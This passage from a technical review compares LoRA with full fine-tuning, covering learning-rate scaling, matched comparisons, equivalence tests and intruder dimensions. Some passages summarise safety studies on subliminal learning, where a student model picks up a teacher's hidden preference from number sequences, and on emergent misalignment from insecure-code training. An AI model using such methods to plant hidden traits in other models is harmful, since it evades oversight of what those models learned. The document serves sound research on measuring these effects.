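Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026), in *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning*, removed the ratio in another way, by initialising B randomly and A to zero and using a scaling factor of 1. The best LoRA rate was then close to the full fine-tuning rate at every rank for most of the models they tried. *The Hidden Power of Scaling Factor in LoRA Optimization* confirmed the tenfold ratio at alpha = 16 but found that it shrank as alpha rose. A ratio of ten is therefore a useful starting point for runs with standard initialisation and alpha around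 16 to 32, but it can be far too high with rank-stabilised scaling or a very high alpha.

### Does the best learning rate depend on rank?

Chen and colleagues extended the first-step argument to later steps, when A also changes. For a matrix of width n, they predict that the best learning rate is proportional to 1/√(γrn), so its dependence on rank depends on how γ changes with rank. The table compares rank 256 with rank 4, using the first-step formula for the middle column and their prediction for the last.

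| Scaling factor γ | First update at rank 256, compared with rank 4 at the same learning rate | Best learning rate at rank 256, compared with rank 4 |
|---|---|---|
| alpha/r, alpha fixed | the same | the same |
| alpha/√r, alpha fixed | 8 times as large | about a third |
| constant, such as alpha = r | 64 times as large | an eighth |

Their sweeps broadly support the first and last rows. With alpha/r scaling, the best learning rates for different ranks were usually within a factor of two. With a constant scaling factor, the best rate fell as the rank rose. Their theory assumes very large widths and ranks, a single trainable layer and a simplified version of Adam, so it predicts trends better than exact rates. Thinking Machines Lab's sweeps also fit the first row. The best rate changed by less than a factor of two between ranks 4 and 512 and was lower at rank 1.

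*Function-Space Learning Rates* (2025) tuned B's learning rate separately and found, by contrast, that the best rate for a Llama model rose more than tenfold between ranks 2 and 32 on two continued-pretraining tasks. Dividing by r makes runs at different ranks start alike, but one learning rate may not suit them all.

A safety result from 2026 shows what can go wrong. In subliminal learning, a "teacher" model with a preference, such as a love of cats, writes sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on these numbers can pick up the preference, although the preference never appears in the data. Nief and colleagues had trained students at several LoRA ranks with one learning rate. They found that the effect was strongest at middle ranks and concluded that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA.

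Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, reproduced that pattern with alpha equal to the rank, which makes the scaling factor 1 at every rank. With the same learning rate at every rank, the lowest-rank students barely changed. When they tuned the rate for each rank, the effect no longer peaked at middle ranks but was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily up to rank 256. With 25,800 examples, the rank-1 student named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for the fully fine-tuned student. With 500,000 examples, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly, so LoRA is not necessary for the effect.

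For each rank, Feng and colleagues excluded learning rates that made the student's answers incoherent, then chose the one that gave the strongest preference. Their results therefore show how strong the effect can get at each rank. A researcher who chose the learning rate by held-out loss might see a weaker effect.

### Batch size and target modules

Thinking Machines Lab trained on 10,000 reasoning examples and found that LoRA's loss rose more than full fine-tuning's as the batch size grew. At a batch size of 32, the gap was small and shrank during training, but at large batch sizes it persisted, and raising the rank did not close it. The lab suspects the gap arises because LoRA's product of two matrices is harder to optimise than a single matrix. Both methods reached their lowest loss with small batches, so the gap mostly affects people who use large batches to save time.

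A larger batch also means fewer steps. Over one epoch of 5,000 examples, a batch size of 8 gives 625 steps and a batch size of 64 gives 78. In O'Neill and colleagues' sweeps, the best learning rate hardly changed with batch size, so runs with larger batches took fewer steps of about the same size and ended at a higher loss.

The choice of target modules can matter more than the rank. On Llama-3.1-8B, Thinking Machines Lab compared rank-256 adapters on the attention matrices with rank-128 adapters on the MLP matrices. Both have about 250 million trainable parameters, but the attention-only run did clearly worse. Adding attention adapters to MLP adapters did not improve results. The lab also found that attention-only adapters did worse in a mixture-of-experts model and in reinforcement learning on maths problems.

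The lab's proposed explanation is that early in fine-tuning, the layers with the most parameters have the most influence on what a model learns from each example. In most language models these are the MLP layers, so LoRA can resemble full fine-tuning only if it changes those layers too. If an attention-only adapter produces little misbehaviour, that is therefore weak evidence that full fine-tuning would also produce little.

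### Converting one recipe into another

We can use the first-step formula to compare runs whose settings look very different. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice with two LoRA recipes. One used rank 32, alpha 64 and a learning rate of 0.00001, with adapters on all target modules. The other used a single rank-one adapter with alpha 256 and a learning rate of 0.00002. Their description of the experiments includes these settings but not the scaling rule.

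For the rank-32 recipe the rule matters a great deal. Standard scaling gives a factor of 64/32 = 2. Rank-stabilised scaling gives 64/√32 = 11.3. The first update is proportional to the factor times the learning rate, so with rank-stabilised scaling the run starts out like one with a factor of 1 and a learning rate of

11.3 × 0.00001 ≈ 0.00011

The nominal learning rate is 0.00001, half the 0.00002 commonly used for full fine-tuning, but the converted rate is more than five times 0.00002. Since LoRA usually needs about ten times the full fine-tuning rate, the run is probably a little weak. With standard scaling, the converted rate would be only 0.00002, which is probably far too low.

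For the rank-one recipe, both rules give a factor of 256, because √1 = 1. The converted rate is 256 × 0.00002 = 0.0051. This high rate is misleading when compared with a rank-32 run's, because the rank-one update contains one term while the rank-32 update is a sum of 32. Converting both runs to the same alpha under standard scaling gives a better comparison, because the rank cancels. The table uses alpha = 32 and a matrix with 4096 inputs. Its last row is a reference run at ten times a full fine-tuning rate of 0.00002.

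| Run | Factor | Converted rate at factor 1, same rank | Converted rate at alpha = 32, standard scaling | Steps for A to move by its starting size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 32, alpha = 64, standard, rate 0.00001 | 2 | 0.00002 | 0.00002 | 1,600 |
| r = 32, alpha = 64, rank-stabilised, rate 0.00001 | 11.3 | 0.00011 | 0.00011 | 1,600 |
| r = 1, alpha = 256, either rule, rate 0.00002 | 256 | 0.0051 | 0.00016 | 800 |
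| r = 32, alpha = 32, standard, rate 0.0002 | 1 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | 80 |

The rank-one run and the rank-stabilised run therefore begin at similar strengths per adapted matrix, within a factor of 1.5. The rank-one recipe is much weaker across the whole model because it changes only one matrix.

The conversion doesn't account for how fast A changes. In standard software, A's entries start at a scale of 1/√4096, or about 0.016, and Adam moves each entry by roughly the learning rate per step. Each phase of Rao and colleagues' training lasted about 700 steps, so at a rate of 0.00001 an entry of A could move by about 0.007, less than half its starting scale. A would stay fairly close to its random start, and most of the learning would happen in B. The "equivalent" run, with a factor of 1 and a rate of 0.00011, could move the same entry by 0.08, five times its starting scale, so A could learn which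 features of the input to respond to. The two runs may therefore end up different even though they begin alike.

### What a paper needs to report

*Learning Rate Matters* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 64 papers on improved versions of LoRA. Of these, 46 used one fixed learning rate, and only one tuned the learning rate, batch size and rank together. Loss alone will not reveal a badly chosen strength. When O'Neill and colleagues varied alpha from 16 to 64 at a fixed rank and learning rate, the early updates changed fourfold, but the loss on held-out data changed by less than 0.01 nats per token. Behaviour outside the training data may be more sensitive to strength, since Shuttleworth and colleagues saw forgetting at high learning rates.

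To interpret a LoRA result, a reader needs to know:

- the rank, alpha and the scaling rule, or simply the scaling factor;
- the learning rate, including separate rates for A and B if they differ, and its schedule. O'Neill and colleagues found that at a rate of 0.003, runs that kept the rate constant ended far above their lowest loss;
- the optimiser and any non-standard starting values for A and B;
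- the batch size and the number of steps;
- the target modules, and which layers have adapters;
- which learning rates the researchers tried, and whether they chose between them by loss or by the behaviour under study.

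## How can a LoRA run and a full fine-tuning run be compared fairly?

To find out whether LoRA itself causes a side effect, a researcher can train the same model on the same data with each method and compare the results. The comparison is fair only if the training is about equally strong in both runs. Using the same settings does not guarantee that. The researcher could instead match the runs on a measure of training strength, but different measures often give different results.

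### Equal settings, unequal training

Drake and Eberstadt's insecure-code comparison used the same starting model, data and prompt template for both methods, and each method made one pass through the data. The learning rates were 0.00001 for LoRA and 0.00002 for full fine-tuning. LoRA normally needs a rate about ten times that of full fine-tuning, but here its rate was less than six times as high, even after adjusting for LoRA's scaling factor.

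Other measurements suggest that full fine-tuning was the stronger run. It shifted the model's internal activations on a fixed set of prompts about 1.75 times as far as rank-one LoRA did. It also taught more of the intended behaviour, with the fully fine-tuned model scoring 9.9% on a measure of insecure code and a rank-32 LoRA model from a separate set of runs scoring 1.4%. Stronger training therefore probably doesn't explain why LoRA produced more misaligned answers.

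Drake and Eberstadt repeated full fine-tuning at three learning rates, for one to three epochs, because a weaker run might have produced more misalignment. In every run, at most 1.6% of coherent prose answers were misaligned. The search covered only full fine-tuning, so it does not show how much LoRA's result depends on its settings.

Using the same learning rate for both methods would also make the comparison unfair, because their best rates are so far apart that any shared rate would favor one of them.

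### What to hold equal

One remedy is to tune both methods with equal effort. The researcher tries the same number of learning rates for each method, spread around a sensible value for that method, and picks the best by the same rule. The two selected runs may still differ in strength.

O'Neill and colleagues compared the best runs this way in 72 combinations of model, dataset and batch size. Full fine-tuning had an equal or lower held-out loss every time, but LoRA achieved a median of 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement over the untrained model. A bad learning rate can easily create a larger gap than this. In a later test on a model with 80 billion weights, they first ran full fine-tuning at 2.6 times the rate their own rule recommended. Once they corrected it, the two methods' losses were within 0.003 nats per token of each other. A learning-rate search can also mislead if its range misses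 one method's best rate, or if the rule for choosing the best run has little to do with the behaviour under study.

A second option is to compare checkpoints with equal loss on held-out examples. O'Neill and colleagues checked how well loss tracks quality by scoring 224 fine-tuned models on customers' tasks. Among models that shared a base model, dataset and training method, those with lower loss usually did better, with rank correlations between −0.38 and −0.88. This relationship did not hold between model families. Before fine-tuning, Llama models had lower loss than Qwen models of similar size on some tasks but scored worse on them. Loss may be an equally poor guide for comparing LoRA with full fine-tuning. In Dennis and colleagues' travel-booking experiment, LoRA had lower loss but followed the procedure less well.

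Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, applied a similar criterion within one narrow fine-tuning task. They varied the learning schedule and looked for runs that fitted the data at least as well but stayed better aligned, and found no strong examples. They compared training loss, which a model can also lower by memorising its examples, so held-out loss is the safer choice.

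For emergent misalignment, a more direct choice is to match the two runs on the trained behaviour, such as how often the model writes insecure code. The comparison then shows how much unintended misbehaviour comes with a given amount of the trained behaviour. But the score may be too noisy to match on. In Drake and Eberstadt's LoRA runs, the insecure-code score was 1.4% at rank 1, 3.2% at rank 8, 1.4% at rank 32 and 5.4% at rank 64. Scores can also hit a ceiling. If both models show the trained behaviour every time, one may have reached that point much earlier and kept changing.

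Researchers can also match the size of the update, usually measured as the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The weights then move equally far in both runs, but an update of a given size has a stronger effect along each direction if it uses fewer directions. If an update of size N spreads evenly over k directions, its strength along each is N/√k. That is N/4 for a rank-16 adapter and N/64, or 16 times weaker, for a 4096 × 4096 matrix changed in every direction. Real updates are not spread evenly, so the true ratio is probably smaller. Drake and Eberstadt penalised large updates during full fine-tuning, and misalignment stayed rare.

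Researchers can also match the runs on retained capability, for example by comparing models whose scores on general tests have dropped by the same amount. O'Neill and colleagues found that after about two epochs, scores on the trained task stopped improving while general instruction-following got worse, so two models can be equally good at the task but differ in what they have forgotten. However, a side effect such as misalignment may be hard to separate from lost capability. Domingues and colleagues point out that the usual tests can count lost capability as misalignment. Matching on capability could then remove part of the difference that the researcher wants to measure.

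Comparing whole curves, as Biderman and colleagues did for learning and forgetting, avoids choosing a single stopping point. For a safety experiment, the researcher would plot the side effect against the trained behaviour or the loss for both methods. The two curves sometimes barely overlap, and Liu and colleagues objected that each curve depends on its learning rate. The checkpoints for each curve need to come from one long run. In pilot experiments for the classifier study described below, short separate runs differed from checkpoints of a longer run by 5.5 percentage points at one seed.

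### When the measures disagree

The numbers in this table are invented. They describe two runs on the same harmful dataset, with a checkpoint saved after each epoch.

| Checkpoint | Held-out loss | Size of update | Misaligned share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, epoch 1 | 1.10 | 6 | 2% |
| LoRA, epoch 2 | 0.95 | 10 | 5% |
| LoRA, epoch 3 | 0.85 | 13 | 8% |
| Full fine-tuning, epoch 1 | 1.30 | 10 | 1% |
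| Full fine-tuning, epoch 2 | 1.10 | 15 | 2% |
| Full fine-tuning, epoch 3 | 0.95 | 19 | 5% |

At the end of training, LoRA looks worse, with 8% of answers misaligned against 5% for full fine-tuning. At equal loss, the two methods have the same misalignment rate, 5% at a loss of 0.95 and 2% at a loss of 1.10, though LoRA reaches those losses an epoch earlier. At an equal update size of 10, LoRA looks much worse, with 5% of answers misaligned against 1%.

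No pair of checkpoints in the table matches on both loss and update size, and adding checkpoints would not help, because full fine-tuning moves the weights further than LoRA at any given loss. A researcher therefore has to choose the measure that fits the question. Someone deciding which method to deploy would want both tuned with the same search, because that is how people would use them. For the question of whether low rank itself makes misbehaviour spread, a researcher would learn more from curves plotting that spread against the trained behaviour. A difference between the methods that appears under several measures is less likely to come from the choice of measure.

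### Measuring safety at a given level of capability

In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues at the National Research Council Canada also argue that safety experiments often use arbitrary fine-tuning settings, so it is unclear whether their results apply to a model that anyone would use. People who fine-tune a model for a real job choose its settings by how well it does that job. The settings also differ between studies, which makes results hard to compare. For example, SaLoRA and SafeLoRA, two well-known methods for protecting safety training during LoRA, were tested with different layers, ranks, learning rates, harmful questions and judges.

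Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained four Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 8 billion weights, on five harmless datasets, four of which had answers that a program could check. They trained for five epochs using LoRA at ranks 16 and 64, with adapters on either two attention matrices or every linear layer. They then gave each checkpoint 1,840 harmful requests from four safety benchmarks and used a judge model, Llama Guard, to identify harmful responses.

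The value of measuring both things is clearest in their test of SafeLoRA, which takes a finished LoRA update and projects parts of it onto the directions in which safety training had changed the weights. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B on school maths problems:

| Model | Accuracy on maths | Harmful responses |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 45.9% | 5.1% |
| LoRA, most accurate checkpoint | 68.5% | 6.9% |
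| SafeLoRA, most accurate checkpoint | 67.8% | 3.2% |
| SafeLoRA, safest checkpoint | 49.7% | 2.5% |

Selecting for safety alone would pick the model in the last row, which had learned very little maths. The most accurate SafeLoRA checkpoint was nearly as safe and almost as good at maths as plain LoRA. On science questions, however, the most accurate SafeLoRA version of the same model was less accurate than plain LoRA and more harmful (6.7% against 3.6%).

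A model can be accurate on its training task and still have a misleading safety score. After training on multiple-choice questions with one-letter answers, the most accurate version of Qwen's 4-billion-weight model gave responses rated harmful to 48.7% of requests, up from 27.0%. But models trained on this dataset often answered the safety questions with a single letter too, and Llama Guard judged many of those letters unsafe. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend also reporting perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is according to another language model, to catch incoherent answers.

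The choice of benchmark can also reverse a conclusion. After maths training, Llama-3.1-8B was less harmful than the original model on one benchmark and more harmful on another.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues did not test full fine-tuning, but their procedure extends to it easily. A researcher would choose each method's checkpoint by task accuracy, confirm that it still produces coherent text, and only then compare harmfulness.

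### No significant difference is not equivalence

If a well-matched comparison finds no statistically significant difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning, the methods may behave alike, or the experiment may have been too small or too noisy to detect a difference. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, call reading such results as "no difference" one of the most widespread misinterpretations in science.

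An equivalence test starts from the assumption that the two methods differ by at least a set margin, and the data must rule this out in both directions. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) recommends setting the margin before the experiment, at the smallest difference that would matter in practice. The researcher then calculates a 90% confidence interval for the difference between the methods. The methods count as equivalent if the whole interval lies inside the margin, and the test is inconclusive if the interval crosses the margin's edge. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the procedure consists of two tests, one in each direction, each with a 5% error rate.

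Experiments with few runs can rarely pass an equivalence test. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, reanalyzed an earlier comparison of two ways to train an image model, with two runs of each. The average scores differed by less than 0.006 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which was within the equivalence margin of 0.01, but the comparison still failed the test. They calculated that two runs per method gave only about a 3% chance of passing. Even if the methods were exactly equal, an 80% chance would have required twelve runs of each.

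### A comparison with fifteen seeds

*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, by Alderete, Betageri and colleagues at Fiddler AI, reports the most careful matched comparison so far in a safety application. They trained small models to label user prompts as safe or unsafe, which is how many companies filter chatbot requests. The models had about 400 million weights and came as a pair trained on the same data. One was a decoder, which reads text from left to right as chatbots do, and the other was an encoder, which reads the whole prompt at once.

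Alderete and colleagues trained on 29,095 labelled prompts and tested on 1,709, after removing test prompts that also appeared in the training data. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on safe prompts and the accuracy on unsafe ones. The LoRA runs used rank 16 with adapters on every attention and MLP matrix. Each comparison used 15 random seeds per method, or nine when the model also wrote a reason. They set a margin of 2 percentage points in either direction before any run.

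The comparison began with conventional learning rates, 0.0002 for LoRA and 0.00002 for full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning led by 2 to 3 points in the first three rows.

| Model and output | Learning rates | LoRA | Full fine-tuning | Lead of full fine-tuning (90% interval) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder, label | conventional | 82.57% | 84.63% | 2.06 (1.17 to 2.95) | inconclusive |
| Decoder, label | conventional | 78.0% | 80.8% | 2.75 (1.87 to 3.64) | inconclusive |
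| Decoder, written verdict | conventional | 78.7% | 81.3% | 2.65 (1.59 to 3.70) | inconclusive |
| Decoder, verdict and reason | conventional | 82.7% | 82.6% | −0.08 (−1.25 to 1.08) | equivalent |
| Encoder, label | tuned | 84.45% | 84.07% | −0.37 (−0.75 to 0.00) | equivalent |

They then ran the same search for both methods on the encoder, trying six learning rates from an eighth of each method's conventional rate to five times it. They ran five seeds at each rate and scored them on separate validation data. Both methods did best at a quarter of their conventional rate. At the conventional rate, LoRA scored 3.4 points below its best, and full fine-tuning only 0.2 points below. One likely reason for LoRA's larger drop is that its scaling factor was 16, which made its first updates eight times as large as they would be with alpha = 32 and standard scaling.

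When Alderete and colleagues repeated the encoder comparison at the tuned rates, with 15 seeds per method, LoRA scored 84.45% and full fine-tuning 84.07%. The interval lies well inside the margin and would fit even within a margin of 1 point. Tuning slightly lowered full fine-tuning's test score. At its conventional rate, full fine-tuning would have led tuned LoRA by 0.18 points, which is still a negligible gap.

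Tuning also made LoRA more consistent, reducing the standard deviation across seeds from 1.99 to 0.65 points. At the conventional learning rate, a few bad LoRA runs had lowered the average, but ten of the fifteen LoRA runs scored below the worst fully fine-tuned run.

In the fourth row, the gap depends on what the model learns to write. When the decoder had to give a one-sentence reason after its verdict, LoRA's accuracy rose by 4.0 points and caught up with full fine-tuning, although the reason came too late to affect the verdict. A fixed sentence of the same length did not raise accuracy. Part of the 4.0-point gain may be due to a poorly tuned baseline, since LoRA without the reason scored 1.67 points higher at half the learning rate.

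These results come from models that are tiny by current standards and that classify prompts instead of conversing. Alderete and colleagues searched only the learning rate, and only for the encoder, so nobody knows whether the decoder's gap would also close. The equivalence result covers accuracy on prompts like those in the training data. On other prompts, at the conventional learning rates, the gaps were larger. The LoRA encoder wrongly flagged 37.9% of harmless prompts that looked harmful, compared with 27.1% for the fully fine-tuned one.

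Side effects of this kind also varied much more between seeds than accuracy did. For some models, the standard deviation of the false-flag rate was 13 to 18 points, compared with about 1.5 points for ordinary accuracy. Fifteen seeds may therefore be too few for comparing side effects, even if they are plenty for comparing accuracy.

### How many runs does a low misalignment rate need?

Suppose that a model gives 800 answers and a judge marks 16 as misaligned, a rate of 2% of all answers. If the answers are independent, the standard error is

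√(0.02 × 0.98 / 800) ≈ 0.005

or half a percentage point. The 95% interval runs from about 1% to 3%. For the difference between two such models, the standard error is about 0.7 points, so the rates would have to differ by about 1.4 points to be significant.

This calculation covers only the randomness from sampling answers from one trained model. Training again with a different seed produces a different model, and sampling more answers from the first can't show how much the two differ. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) compared models trained on insecure code with models trained on secure code, using two seeds for most models. In three of the eleven models tested with both seeds, the insecure-code version was significantly more misaligned than the secure-code version with only one of the seeds.

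Drake and Eberstadt's results also show how much seeds matter. With LoRA, the insecure-code model's misalignment rate was 3.31 points higher than the secure-code model's, with an interval of 0.84 to 6.28 points. Sampling error alone, for four runs of 800 answers each, would give an interval less than a quarter as wide, about 0.6 points either way.

Knopov and Shvai's formula combines both sources of error. For an 80% chance of passing an equivalence test when the methods are truly equal, each method needs about

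n ≥ 17.1 × (σ² + v) / δ²

runs, where σ is the standard deviation between seeds, v is the squared sampling error within one run and δ is the margin. Knopov and Shvai developed it for a different score, but it depends only on these variances. The table applies it to a misalignment rate of 2% of all answers and a margin of 1 point.

| Standard deviation between seeds | Runs per method, 800 answers each | Runs per method, 8,000 answers each |
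|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 5 | 1 |
| 0.5 points | 9 | 5 |
| 1 point | 22 | 18 |
| 2 points | 73 | 69 |

Knopov and Shvai's correction for small samples adds about one run to most of these, and they advise using at least five. Extra answers help only when results from different seeds agree closely. If they differ by a point or more, only more training runs help.

Alderete and colleagues could afford 15 seeds because their models were so small that all their experiments together cost $88.60 in rented computing. Most safety researchers cannot afford to fully fine-tune a 32-billion-weight model dozens of times. A wider margin reduces the cost quickly, because the number of runs needed is inversely proportional to the square of the margin. With a margin of 3 points and a standard deviation of 2, nine runs per method would be enough. But such a test could not distinguish a model that gives misaligned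 answers 2% of the time from one that does so 4% of the time.

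## Do the two methods change the weights in different ways?

Comparing how two models behave takes many training runs, because side effects vary so much between seeds. Comparing their weights takes fewer, and a researcher who has the original model can study the update directly. Because LoRA limits the update's rank, LoRA and full fine-tuning must produce different updates, but it is less obvious whether that difference affects what the model does.

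### Splitting a matrix into directions

The singular value decomposition (SVD) rewrites any matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece of the matrix takes the component of the input along vᵢ, multiplies it by the number σᵢ, and outputs the result along uᵢ. The vectors uᵢ and vᵢ are singular vectors, and σᵢ is a singular value. All the uᵢ are at right angles to one another, and so are all the vᵢ. The largest singular value comes first by convention, so the leading singular vectors are the directions in which the matrix acts most strongly.

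A 3 × 3 matrix with 3, 2 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere has singular values 3, 2 and 1, and its singular vectors are the three axes. Adding a rank-one change of strength θ along d = (1, 1, 1)/√3, a direction at equal angles to all three axes, adds θ/3 to every entry. The table shows how the leading singular vector changes as θ grows, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

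| Strength θ | Largest singular value | Leading vector's similarity to the closest original singular vector | Leading vector's similarity to d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 3.51 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 4.31 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 12.07 | 0.63 | 1.00 |

At strength 1, the change only tilts the old leading vector. At strength 2, the leading vector is closer to d than to any axis, and at strength 10 it is almost exactly d.

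In three dimensions, every vector has a similarity of at least 1/√3, or 0.58, to one of the axes. In n dimensions this minimum is 1/√n, which is 0.016 for a 4096 × 4096 matrix. A random direction in a matrix of that size usually has a similarity of about 0.06 to the closest axis. A large matrix can therefore gain a strong direction that resembles none of its old ones.

### Intruder dimensions

Shuttleworth and colleagues define an intruder dimension as a singular vector of the fine-tuned matrix whose cosine similarity to every singular vector of the original matrix is below a threshold ε.

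1. Compute the SVD of the original matrix and of the fine-tuned one.
2. Take the k leading singular vectors of the fine-tuned matrix, usually ten.
3. For each of these, find its highest similarity to any singular vector of the original matrix.
4. If that is below ε, for example 0.5, count the vector as an intruder.
5. Repeat for every weight matrix and add up the counts.

On RoBERTa, LoRA consistently produced intruders on all six classification tasks at ranks up to 16. Llama-2-7B models trained with LoRA on code or maths had them at ranks up to 256, but a rank-2048 adapter trained on maths had none. Fully fine-tuned models almost never had one among their ten leading vectors, even when Shuttleworth and colleagues loosened the threshold to between 0.6 and 0.9. Full fine-tuning made small adjustments to the strong directions already there.

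*VeFA* (2025) also reports intruders in a larger RoBERTa model, and *The Intruder Threshold* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) reports them in several newer language models, including one with no attention modules. But the contrast with full fine-tuning is clearest for the strongest directions. When Shuttleworth and colleagues looked beyond the ten strongest directions in models trained on code instructions, LoRA and full fine-tuning had similar numbers of new directions. They suggest that moving from ordinary text to code requires a larger change.

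The number of intruders also depends on the settings. For rank-8 adapters on RoBERTa, the number rose with the learning rate and the amount of training data, while for a rank-1 adapter it levelled off. Fixing alpha at 8, instead of setting it to twice the rank, produced intruders even at high ranks that otherwise had few or none.

The effect of rank is harder to isolate. For RoBERTa, Shuttleworth and colleagues set alpha to twice the rank and kept alpha times the learning rate at 0.0024. The learning rate therefore fell from 0.0012 at rank 1 to about 0.00002 at rank 64, so A moved much less in the high-rank runs. That could explain part of the drop in intruders at higher ranks, since freezing A and training only B also reduced them sharply. Xie and Alanwar kept the learning rate fixed and found the opposite trend, with the share of Mistral-7B's adapted matrices that had an intruder rising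 from 49% at rank 8 to 91% at rank 256. They also set alpha to twice the rank, which keeps the scaling factor at 2, so the early updates grew with the rank.

### Shrinking an intruder after training

Intruders and forgetting tend to occur together. Across the RoBERTa learning-rate runs, the rank correlation between the two was 0.97, and across the Llama-2-7B checkpoints it was 0.59. A strong run could cause both, so Shuttleworth and colleagues changed the intruders directly. They took each trained model, found the strongest intruder in every matrix that had one, and replaced the fine-tuned matrix with

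W + update + (λ − 1)σuvᵀ

where σuvᵀ is the intruder's piece of the SVD. Setting λ to 1 changes nothing, and setting it to 0 removes the intruder. They then measured task accuracy again, along with forgetting, here the rise in loss on text like the original training data. The table gives some of their results, with changes relative to the unaltered LoRA model.

| Model and training data | Rank | λ | Change in task accuracy | Change in forgetting |
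|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, duplicate questions | 8 | 0.7 | 0.0% | −33.2% |
| Llama-2-7B, maths | 256 | 0.3 | −0.1% | −33.3% |
| Llama-2-7B, code | 256 | 0.3 | −4.3% | −12.8% |
| Llama-2-7B, maths | 16 | 0.3 | −15.0% | −46.5% |
| RoBERTa, MNLI | 1 | 0.1 | −18.7% | −13.3% |

In the first two rows, shrinking the intruder removed a third of the forgetting with almost no loss in task performance, so the intruder was stronger than the task required. At low rank, shrinking it heavily also removed much of what the model had learned. Shrinking it mildly (λ of 0.7 or 0.9) usually had little effect on accuracy.

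As a control, Shuttleworth and colleagues shrank an original singular vector of similar strength, and forgetting increased. This shows that weakening a strong direction doesn't always reduce forgetting. But the model had relied on that vector since pretraining, so the increase was to be expected. A closer control would shrink another part of LoRA's own update by the same amount.

The experiment is good evidence that intruders cause part of the forgetting in LoRA models. They cannot be the main cause of forgetting in general, because the fully fine-tuned RoBERTa models had almost no intruders but forgot more on all six tasks. The experiment measured only task accuracy and loss on ordinary text, so it doesn't show whether shrinking an intruder would restore refusals or reduce misaligned answers.

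### How many directions does an update use?

Biderman and colleagues applied the SVD to the update itself in Llama-2-7B models they had fully fine-tuned on up to 20 billion tokens of code. To account for 90% of the variance in each matrix's update, they needed 10 to 100 times as many leading singular components as the rank of a typical adapter, even at the earliest checkpoint, after 250 million tokens. The number grew with more training and was higher in MLP modules than in attention modules.

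Full fine-tuning may use more directions than the task needs. Biderman and colleagues point out that a low-rank solution may exist even if full fine-tuning doesn't find it. They also reproduced a similar spread of singular values by adding faint random noise to a weight matrix. Their analysis covered only continued pretraining, but Xie and Alanwar found a similar pattern with much less data. After 1,000 steps of full fine-tuning, the updates were spread over roughly 385 directions in Qwen2.5-7B and 345 in Llama-3.1-8B.

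LoRA updates, by contrast, often use far fewer directions than their rank allows. One way to measure this is the stable rank:

stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

Suppose a rank-16 update has one singular value of 10 and fifteen of 2. Its stable rank is (100 + 60)/100 = 1.6, because one direction dominates. If all sixteen singular values were equal, the stable rank would be 16.

Awofeso, Orvieto and Geiping (2025), in *Understanding LoRA Update Complexity Through Stable Rank*, trained two sizes of RoBERTa on three tasks, at LoRA ranks from 1 up to the full width of the matrix. For each configuration, they tried a range of learning rates and chose one by validation performance. The stable rank of the LoRA update stayed within a narrow range and grew much more slowly than the nominal rank. They suspect the cause is how the optimiser trains LoRA's two matrices, since a full-rank adapter could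 in principle represent any update.

A theoretical result is consistent with this. *Rank-Efficient LoRA via Joint Tangent-Space Optimization under Isotropic Curvature* (2026) proves that, under plain gradient descent and some further conditions, the stable rank of each LoRA step is at most a constant times the stable rank of the full gradient. If the gradient has only a few strong directions, increasing the LoRA rank need not add many more to the step. The constant is large, and most experiments use Adam, so the theorem is only a partial explanation.

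LoRA's scaling factor, alpha, also matters here. Shuttleworth and colleagues measured effective rank, another estimate of how many directions an update uses, for RoBERTa models trained on MNLI. It was consistently above 400 for full fine-tuning. For a rank-768 adapter, which is full rank for this model, it was above 100 with alpha at twice the rank and below 50 with alpha fixed at 8. An adapter reported as "rank 256" may therefore mostly use a few dozen directions or fewer, and raising the rank is an imperfect substitute for full fine-tuning.

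### How strong must a new direction be?

In the 3 × 3 example, the added direction took over gradually. Large matrices behave differently. A weak random direction leaves the leading singular vectors almost unchanged, and a new one appears only above a certain strength. Shuttleworth and colleagues gave a rough rule, that an intruder should appear when the added direction is stronger than the matrix's largest singular value. Xie and Alanwar calculated a more precise threshold from the singular values of the original matrix. For a square matrix with n singular values, it is

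threshold = 1/φ, where φ = (1/n) Σ z/(z² − σᵢ²)

and z is a number slightly above the largest singular value. If nearly all the singular values were close to zero, φ would be about 1/z and the threshold would be about the largest singular value, as in the rough rule. Singular values near the top make φ larger and so lower the threshold. For a large square matrix of random numbers, the threshold is half the largest singular value.

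The formula assumes that the new direction is random relative to the matrix's own singular vectors. It also depends on how far z is above the largest singular value. When Xie and Alanwar varied that gap from 0.01% to 3%, the typical threshold changed by a factor of 2.2 to 2.4 in the standard text-generating models.

The threshold depends only on the original weights, but predicting whether a given adapter will produce an intruder also requires the strength of the adapter's strongest direction. If the threshold is 3 and that strength is 1.5, the adapter should produce an intruder only once its update is doubled. Xie and Alanwar tested this on 18 adapters for seven models. They scaled each adapter's update up and down over a hundredfold range and recorded the scale at which the first intruder appeared in each matrix.

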